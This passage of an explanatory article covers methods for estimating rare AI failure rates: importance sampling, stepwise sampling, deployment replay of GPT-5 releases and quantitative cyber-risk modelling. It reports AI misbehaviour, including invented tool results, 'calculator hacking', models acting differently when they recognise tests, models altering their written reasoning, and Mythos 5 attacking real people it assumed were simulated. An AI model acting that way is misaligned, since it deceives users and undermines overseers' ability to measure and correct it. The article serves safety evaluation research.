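The 74% could include many false alarms by the automated grader. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never failed. Reweighting doesn't correct these mistakes.

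Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, it rose from about one in 200 billion to one in 700 with the wording most likely to produce a harmful answer. A low estimate for one message to the refund agent is therefore little reassurance about a customer who words the same request differently.

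To cover more inputs, evaluators can estimate each test query's elicitation probability by importance sampling, then use extreme value theory to forecast the highest probability among queries they did not test. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their rephrased requests to predict the highest probabilities in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easy test because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

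### Failures that the altered model rarely produces

Importance sampling is correct on average if the altered model can produce every failure the real one can, but an estimate from one set of runs can still be far off. Suppose the refund agent can disclose an address either by stating it or by pasting in a whole order record, and each happens once in 20,000 answers. The altered agent states the address in 20% of its answers but pastes in a record only once in 100,000.

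In 500 runs, there is a 99.5% chance that the altered agent never pastes in a record. If it never does, the estimate is about one in 20,000, half the true rate, and its calculated standard error is misleadingly small. In the other 0.5% of cases, a pasted record appears with a weight of 5, and the estimate jumps to about 1%, 100 times too high. The average over many repetitions is correct, but nearly every individual estimate is too low.

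Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two requirements for a good altered model. If the true failure probability is μ, the altered model fails with probability r and the evaluator draws N answers, the variance of the estimate is

(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

The first term shrinks as the altered model fails more often. D measures how much the altered model's mix of failures differs from the real model's, and is zero if they match. Making a model fail more often can therefore worsen the estimate if the model mostly learns to fail in one way.

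Yang and colleagues train the altered model with a signal that rewards progress towards the failure and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The signal does not have to define the failure exactly. If the failure is an agent obtaining extra permissions and then deleting data, rewarding any attempt to delete data may work, because every such failure includes one. A signal that favours only some of the ways to fail is more harmful than one that is too broad, because the altered model may not learn the others.

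Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events in two small language models, comparing its estimates with reference probabilities they had estimated independently. For simple events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training was counted. With 128 answers per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is far from precise, but it may be good enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion. They also warn that the weights in a sample cannot show whether the altered model is neglecting a way to fail that never appeared in that sample.

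### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Evaluators can also break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If reaching the failure takes four steps, and each happens one time in ten once the previous step has happened, the overall probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1/10,000.

A few hundred samples can estimate each step, whereas the same number of ordinary runs would probably never reach the end.

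*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea while the model is writing. The original model writes all the text, but the program pauses at intervals and shifts computation to the partly written answers that look most likely to end in failure. Suppose it starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and ten look dangerous after the first sentence. It copies these until there are 500, and cuts the other 990 to 500. The dangerous group keeps its total weight of 1%, so each copy has a weight of 1/50,000. If five of the copies and none of the other answers end in failure, the estimate is 5/50,000, or 1 in 10,000.

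The estimate is correct on average even if the program is wrong about which answers look dangerous, but these errors make the estimate noisier. Liu and colleagues got the best results by using the model's internal activity early in the answer, when the words give little information, and a toxicity score later.

One comparison of the methods used a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts from a given opening. With 14,336 stories, ordinary sampling would find no toxic story 84% of the time. The best version of the new method gave an estimate of zero in about 3% of runs. Its average over 40 runs was within 4% of the reference value, while the average from the method of Angell and colleagues was 35% too high, but individual runs varied so much that chance could easily explain the gap between the two averages. Judged by the variance of its estimates,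 the new method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

Its clearer advantage is that evaluators can reuse the samples if they change the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, most versions of their method still gave estimates within about 2% of the reference probability. Reused importance samples gave estimates about 60% too low, because the altered models had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. With reusable samples, a company that expects its refund or privacy rules to change would not have to repeat the sampling each time.

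Some stepwise methods miss very rare failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that repeatedly changes an answer and uses a score to decide which changes to keep. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none. An estimate of zero from such a method may mean only that the search got stuck. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for comparing these methods that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety decisions.

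### A chain of prompts for models behind an interface

The methods for sampling answers described so far need the model's weights or internal activity, which most companies that buy access to a model don't have. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only prompts and answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They vary the prompt and estimate how often the resulting prompts trigger wasteful behaviour, such as an extremely long answer.

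For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, failure meant producing at least 20,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. The researchers started with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the answers exceeded 878 tokens. They then varied the 100 prompts behind those answers to build a new group of 1,000 that all exceeded 878 tokens. The longest tenth of that group exceeded 1,719, and the longest tenth of the next exceeded 8,118. In the last group, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens, which gives

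0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%,

or about one prompt in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries, because each new group reused the 100 prompts it started from. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer. For GPT-5.4, 1,900 queries gave an estimate of 1.3%.

In four settings, the average of five such estimates fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered.

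The greater difficulty is deciding what population of prompts the probability describes. The test prompts are strings of 40 tokens that a mathematical rule generates from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a separate language model. Few customers write prompts like these, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. The estimate can also vary greatly with the model that supplies the vocabulary. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of an overlong answer was 54.5% with its own vocabulary and 0.93% with another model's.

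Eshra and colleagues therefore say their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The figures can still help compare models on the same prompts. With a common vocabulary, the probability of an overlong answer ranged from 0.4% to 100% across ten open-weight models. To estimate its own risk, the refund company would have to replace the random strings with a realistic distribution of customer messages.

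### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from the highest scores | Word probabilities, or many answers to each query | Measuring how close each query comes to failing | Kinds of input absent from the test, and scores that leave the straight line |
| Importance sampling | The model's weights | Building the altered model, then hundreds of answers per query | Ways to fail that the altered model rarely shows, and every query not tested |
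| Splitting partly written answers | Internal activity, for the best results | Thousands of answers per query for very rare failures | Failures that give no early sign, and every query not tested |
| Building a chain of prompts | Prompts and answers only | 200 to 3,700 queries per estimate in the published tests | Prompts that the generator rarely or never produces |

If the refund company rents its model from a supplier, it probably can't use importance sampling itself. It could ask the supplier to do so, or run each test message many times and extrapolate. Repeated runs give only rough estimates, because 100 answers aren't enough to distinguish an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 from one in a million. The company can fit a line to extrapolate from only if some messages fail often enough to measure.

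Schwarzer and Niekum point out that methods that deliberately produce many severe failures can be dangerous even in testing, which is partly why they prefer extrapolation. An altered refund agent should have access only to invented customers and a disconnected payment system. If a model might write working instructions for a weapon, such a test would produce the material the developer wants to keep from spreading.

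The methods also estimate different things. Importance sampling can estimate that one message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a disclosure, but the company's monthly risk depends on how often customers send that message and thousands of others. Extrapolation accounts for the variety of messages only if the test set resembles what customers send. With good access, the company could use importance sampling to estimate each test message's chance of producing a disclosure, and extrapolation to forecast the highest chance among untested messages.

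Neither step adds a kind of message that the test lacks. If 1,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no request to forward an order confirmation, such requests could still make up to 0.3% of use by the rule of three, or 300 conversations a month. Collecting more answers to the existing test messages would not lower that limit. The company would have to draw more conversations from real traffic, or think of the missing request and test it deliberately.

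## Replaying past conversations with a new model

The refund company's 60 scenarios may leave out whole kinds of customer request, but its records contain everything customers have asked the old agent. The company could cut off each recorded conversation after a customer's message and let the new agent write the next reply. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues compared the method's forecasts with the rates they measured after release, a comparison that developers rarely publish.

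### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message, and the new model writes the next reply in a simulation of the product's normal environment. Because the messages are a random sample of real use, nobody has to guess how common each kind of request is.

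An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list, write grading instructions for each kind, and freeze those instructions. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. After the release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model, so a change of grader can't explain a gap between the two rates. But a mistake that the grader makes both times would go unnoticed, so the method forecasts how often the grader will flag a reply, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves.

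Suppose the refund company replays 50,000 random customer messages, and 75 of the new agent's replies (0.15%) contain a forbidden promise. If conversations average six replies, the agent will write 600,000 replies a month, and the forecast is 900 forbidden promises a month. The 95% interval due to chance variation in the sample is about 710 to 1,130.

The replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how the customer would have responded to the new agent. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

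### The test on four GPT-5 releases

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They used conversations with each version to forecast how often the next version would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate speech. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

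The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new predictions. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't influence the predictions. However, OpenAI did not have the new predictions when it released the model.

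Some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
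| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), half the forecasts across all the releases were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The other five were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The worst of these was for calculator hacking, which happened 21 times as often as forecast. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer.

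Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was also the audit's one success. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release. They know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and they found none. At that rate, their sample of about 700,000 replies would contain about 20 cases, and almost certainly at least ten. The conclusion assumes that ten cases are enough for the audit to detect a new kind of misbehaviour, and one past success is little evidence for that.

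### Why correlation and direction are not calibration

Across 60 forecasts (20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three releases), the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. A high correlation does not show that the forecasts were close to the actual rates. It would be 1 even if every forecast were exactly ten times too low, because a constant factor moves all the points by the same distance on a logarithmic scale and leaves them on a straight line.

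A high correlation is also easy to get when some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. The simulation's predictions have a correlation of 0.88 with the published GPT-5.4 rates, but assuming that each rate is unchanged from GPT-5.2 gives 0.87.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulation predicted which rates would rise and which would fall. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, covering nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, 13 of the 27 rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because none of the versions gave an unsafe answer to the prompts about extremism. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right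 on 8 and Challenging Prompts on 9.

A forecast can predict the direction of a change correctly and still be far off on the rate. The simulated rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 1.3 for GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose to 4.6. The direction is easier to predict because it comes from comparing two simulated rates. An error that lowers both by the same factor doesn't change which is higher, but it still makes the forecast too low.

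Knowing whether the rate will rise or fall may be enough for a developer choosing between two versions. The refund company needs an estimate of the rate itself, with a range, to compare with its budget of 2,800 forbidden promises a month. If its forecast of 900 is as accurate as the typical OpenAI forecast, there is only an even chance that the true number is between 600 and 1,350. For GPT-5.4, 19 of the 20 actual rates were within a factor of four of the forecast, which for the refund company would mean 225 to 3,600. OpenAI's errors may be a poor guide to another company's product, but they show that the interval of 710 to 1,130 could be much too narrow.

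### The forecast of no change

The easiest way to forecast a new version's failure rates is to assume they will equal the old version's. This works well when a release changes little, and 9 of GPT-5.4's 20 rates were within a factor of 1.5 of GPT-5.2's.

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

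The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation did worst on untrue facts, where it forecast that the rate would halve but the rate rose. Without that category, its average score would have been better than that of assuming no change. The researchers had also originally copied GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which gave a p-value of 0.20. The result therefore shows only that 20 categories were not enough to separate the two methods, not that assuming no change is better.

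The simulation's forecasts were somewhat better than those based on the difficult prompts. To turn scores on the difficult prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. The simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The original forecasts, made before the release, gave a p-value of 0.13. A line fitted to three points is also a weak baseline. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line forecast 0.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

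In the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast 8 times. This result is of limited use to a developer, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and the no-change forecast is bound to do badly on the ones that do. Developers can only see in advance where the two forecasts disagree. On the published figures, the forecasts differed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 8 categories, and each was closer in 4 of them. The simulation correctly forecast that false claims about tools would triple, but it also forecast a steep fall in calculator hacking, which in fact tripled.

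A large simulated change therefore justifies investigating before release, but not yet discarding the old rate. The refund company can get the no-change forecast with little extra work by grading a sample of its old agent's real replies.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4, after its release, replay its own conversations. Any difference between the rates in that replay and GPT-5.4's actual rates came from the environment. Any difference between the results of replaying GPT-5.4's conversations and GPT-5.2's came from changes in what people asked and in the earlier replies.

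The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main problem was software, since fixed, that generated replies differently from the live product. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel each other, so fixing one may make some forecasts worse.

The refund company can look for such errors before release by replaying conversations with its old agent. Suppose the old agent made forbidden promises in 0.2% of its real replies but makes them in only 0.1% of replayed ones. Replaying then seems to halve the rate, so the forecast of 0.15% for the new agent should perhaps be doubled to 0.3%, or 1,800 promises a month. In the nine categories where OpenAI's published figures allow this correction, it would have reduced the average forecast error for GPT-5.4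 only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4. The correction can't help with errors that affect only the new model.

The actual rate also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, weekly rates varied more while one model was in service than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions during that time may explain part of this variation. For the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. For the refund company, even a forecast that was exactly right for December could be wrong for January.

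### When a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations also reduces a bias that affects tests in general, which comes from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its failure rate in the test will differ from its failure rate in use.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out the model.

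Recognising a test when asked is different from acting on it, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. Such thoughts appeared in 62% of transcripts from tests for scheming and 76% of those from tests for cheating, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones.

A model can also recognise an evaluation without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being in an evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour appear to be weakening, based on the institute's tests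 of unreleased models.

The effect on a measured failure rate is simple to calculate. If a model recognises a share a of its inputs as tests, the measured rate is

a × (failure rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when it does not).

Suppose the refund agent fails in 0.5% of the conversations it believes are tests and 2% of the others. If it recognises 90% of the company's scenarios as tests, the measured failure rate is 0.65%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate with customers is 1.9%, about three times as high. The scenarios share this error, so writing more of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate with customers.

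The company can't correct its test results by multiplying them by three, because the bias can go either way. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that, as expected, making a model less aware of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and making it more aware reduced it. But a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), found the opposite. All six models in the study respected warnings less often in a test than in roughly similar real coding tasks, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

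The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it checked whether they respected warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it checked whether they resisted malicious instructions hidden in the text. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for such an instruction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating their failure rates.

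A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

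Developers seldom measure how large the bias is. In its review of a later model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse.

### Agents that use tools

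The similar detection rates for real and simulated traffic were measured in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. An agent is harder to replay because its behaviour depends on what its tools return. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and the files and websites it used may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

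Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. They gave it the record of the original task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the third model picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of it, the third model did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

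The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, it misbehaved at close to the real rates. This is good evidence that the simulated environment is realistic. It does not test a forecast, because GPT-5.4 was already in use and the researchers did not compare their forecasts for its successor, GPT-5.5, with that model's later rates.

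OpenAI warned in December 2026 that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that a task is artificial, and that more capable models notice them more easily. An environment that seems realistic to one model may therefore not seem realistic to the next. The refund agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the simulated order system shows a parcel as delivered in one message and missing in the next, the agent may suspect that it is being tested, or may promise a refund it would not have promised with consistent information.

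OpenAI has kept using the method for coding agents. Its simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol flagged about 1 in 400 employee tasks for actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, produced about half as many serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

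That drop need not mean that serious misbehaviour halved, because graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. OpenAI also tested models by instructing them to alter their reasoning. On reasoning of medium length, GPT-6 Astra did so 61% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16%. If a new model reveals less in its reasoning, graders may miss more of its misbehaviour both before and after release. The forecast would then match the measured rate even though both were too low.

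### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's conversations because they are private. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, could replace them. Volunteers shared these chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team had each new model write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

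Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations were with models from before the behaviour appeared.

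Some forecasts miss by much more than the average error of 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis that covered more models, found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. For a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies, that range is about 1 to 110.

The forecasts were much worse for six agentic behaviours, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Outsiders also cannot see the model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

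Public conversations can still help outsiders compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked these models almost identically, possibly because both mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about rare and serious failures, and rankings don't show how often a model fails.

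WildChat's accuracy may not hold for other developers, because OpenAI compared WildChat only with its own product and the conversations came from older OpenAI models. A developer that keeps its conversations private could help outsiders by publishing the same comparison for its own models.

### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling, much as importance sampling does with answers.

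Replaying old conversations will not reveal a problem that depends on a new kind of use. If the company lets its new agent change delivery addresses, customers will start asking for that, and some will try to redirect other people's parcels. The old conversations contain few such requests, because the old agent couldn't carry them out. The four GPT-5 releases were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method works when a model's capabilities change greatly.

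Some existing uses were also missing, because the researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. The rates may differ for those groups. The refund company would make a similar mistake if it left out conversations with photos of damaged goods, since customers may argue hardest for a refund in those.

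## From failure rates to the probability of harm

Even an accurate failure rate does not show how much harm the failures cause. If the refund agent tells someone another customer's address, that person may ignore it. The customer is harmed only if someone uses the address and the company's other safeguards fail, and the amount of harm depends on what the customer loses.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence happens, and the harm that results. They argue that AI companies' safety policies mostly set limits on what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk. A high score on a hacking benchmark does not show how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack or what the attacks will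 cost.

### A scenario with three steps

Suppose the refund company lets its new agent change delivery addresses, and fraudsters try to redirect other people's parcels. A fraud succeeds only if the agent reveals a customer's order details, the fraudster uses them to pass an identity check, and the parcel arrives before the customer notices. The company expects 1,000 attempts a year and a $200 loss from each success.

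It doesn't know how likely each step is, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each probability is either 10% or 50%, with even odds. In every run of the simulation, the company draws a probability for each step and multiplies the three. It can draw them independently, or draw once and use the same value for all three:

| Steps with a 50% probability | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Share of runs, drawn independently | Share of runs, drawn together |
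|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 12.5% | 50% |
| One | 0.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Two | 2.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| All three | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| **Average chance of success** | | **2.7%** | **6.3%** |

The expected loss is $5,400 a year if the company draws the probabilities independently and $12,600 if it draws them together, even though each step's probability averages 30% in both cases. Drawing them together raises the average loss because the simulation multiplies the probabilities. The ten retailers' shared flaw left the average number of failures unchanged because that number is a sum.

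The steps are likely to be correlated. A fraudster with a better language model can write more convincing messages at every step, and an analyst who underestimates fraudsters at one step will probably underestimate them at the next.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed published attempt at such a calculation for AI misuse. It models nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fake invoices to a state stealing weapons designs. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

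They began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review. In one scenario, criminal groups break into small and medium-sized businesses, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom:

10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, with best guesses from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting the data. The chance of success would be 0.1% if every step were at the bottom of its estimated range and 43% if every step were at the top.

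The researchers next estimated how AI changes these numbers, using two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench is a set of hacking-contest puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities. They showed experts a benchmark task and asked, for example, how many groups would carry out such attacks if criminals had an AI system able to solve it. Some of the links between the benchmarks and the estimates were weak. For example, the researchers used Cybench to estimate success in ransom negotiations because they had no better indicator.

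The experts used a version of the Delphi method, in which panel members make estimates separately, learn one another's reasons and then estimate again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) used the method over three rounds with 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. The cyber study invited 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, so they covered only one scenario, the ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts for all nine scenarios.

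The estimates were then connected by a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show what each uncertain quantity depends on. Here the benchmark results affect the number of attackers, the attempts, the steps and the damage. In each Monte Carlo run, the program picked one expert at random and drew every quantity from that expert's distributions. This keeps a pessimist's estimates together within a run, but it does not allow for an expert who is wrong in the same direction at every step.

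For the ransomware scenario, the Claude panel's estimates gave these most likely values, with ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| | AI systems of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks shown to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |
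| Total harm per year | $103m ($9m to $1.7bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

For the systems of late 2025, the top of the range for total harm is about 200 times the bottom. The more capable AI roughly doubles the most likely value, so the uncertainty is far larger than the effect the study set out to measure. Comparing the $103 million with the $102 million baseline doesn't show whether AI made a difference, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while $103 million is the most likely value in a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

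Murray and colleagues compared averages and found that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that decrease comes from the method. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, which pull up an average, and Claude often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the expected harm could fall even if the best guess stayed the same.

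On the one scenario that both panels estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

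Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities and that defenders do not improve. They suggest multiplying the estimates by the probability that an attacker gets past the AI's safeguards, but leave this factor out because determined attackers usually can. These assumptions may make the estimates too high, but experts find it hard to allow for rare, enormously damaging attacks, which could make the estimates too low.

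### Language models as the expert panel

Expert panels are slow and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which shares an author with the cyber study, tested whether language models can replace such panels, using quantities whose true values were known. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark, then showed a panel the other agents' results and descriptions of all the agents. Each panel was one language model playing five security experts, and its prediction was the average of their answers.

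Calibration was measured by grouping predictions into bands ten percentage points wide and comparing the average prediction in each band with the actual success rate. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the gap averaged between 1.6 and 4.1 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. Individual predictions were off by more, 4.5 to 6.1 points on average. The gaps for bands are smaller because predictions that are too high and too low cancel out within a band. Predicting the average success rate of the other agents instead would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

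Two of the three benchmarks were too small to test calibration closely. With 40 tasks per agent, even a perfectly calibrated panel could have shown a gap of about 4 points by chance. The third benchmark, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks, so chance would rarely produce a gap above 0.6 points. The two models had gaps of 2.2 and 2.6 points there, which means they were slightly but detectably miscalibrated.

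The panels used the evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the panels' predictions for Cybench and CyberGym no longer rose with the true scores. Memory of published scores does not explain the panels' accuracy on Cybench, since the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall the scores without seeing the other results.

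The panel members' individual ranges of plausible values were much less reliable than the averages. They contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated intervals. Entering them into a simulation as 90% intervals would make the final range too narrow.

### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

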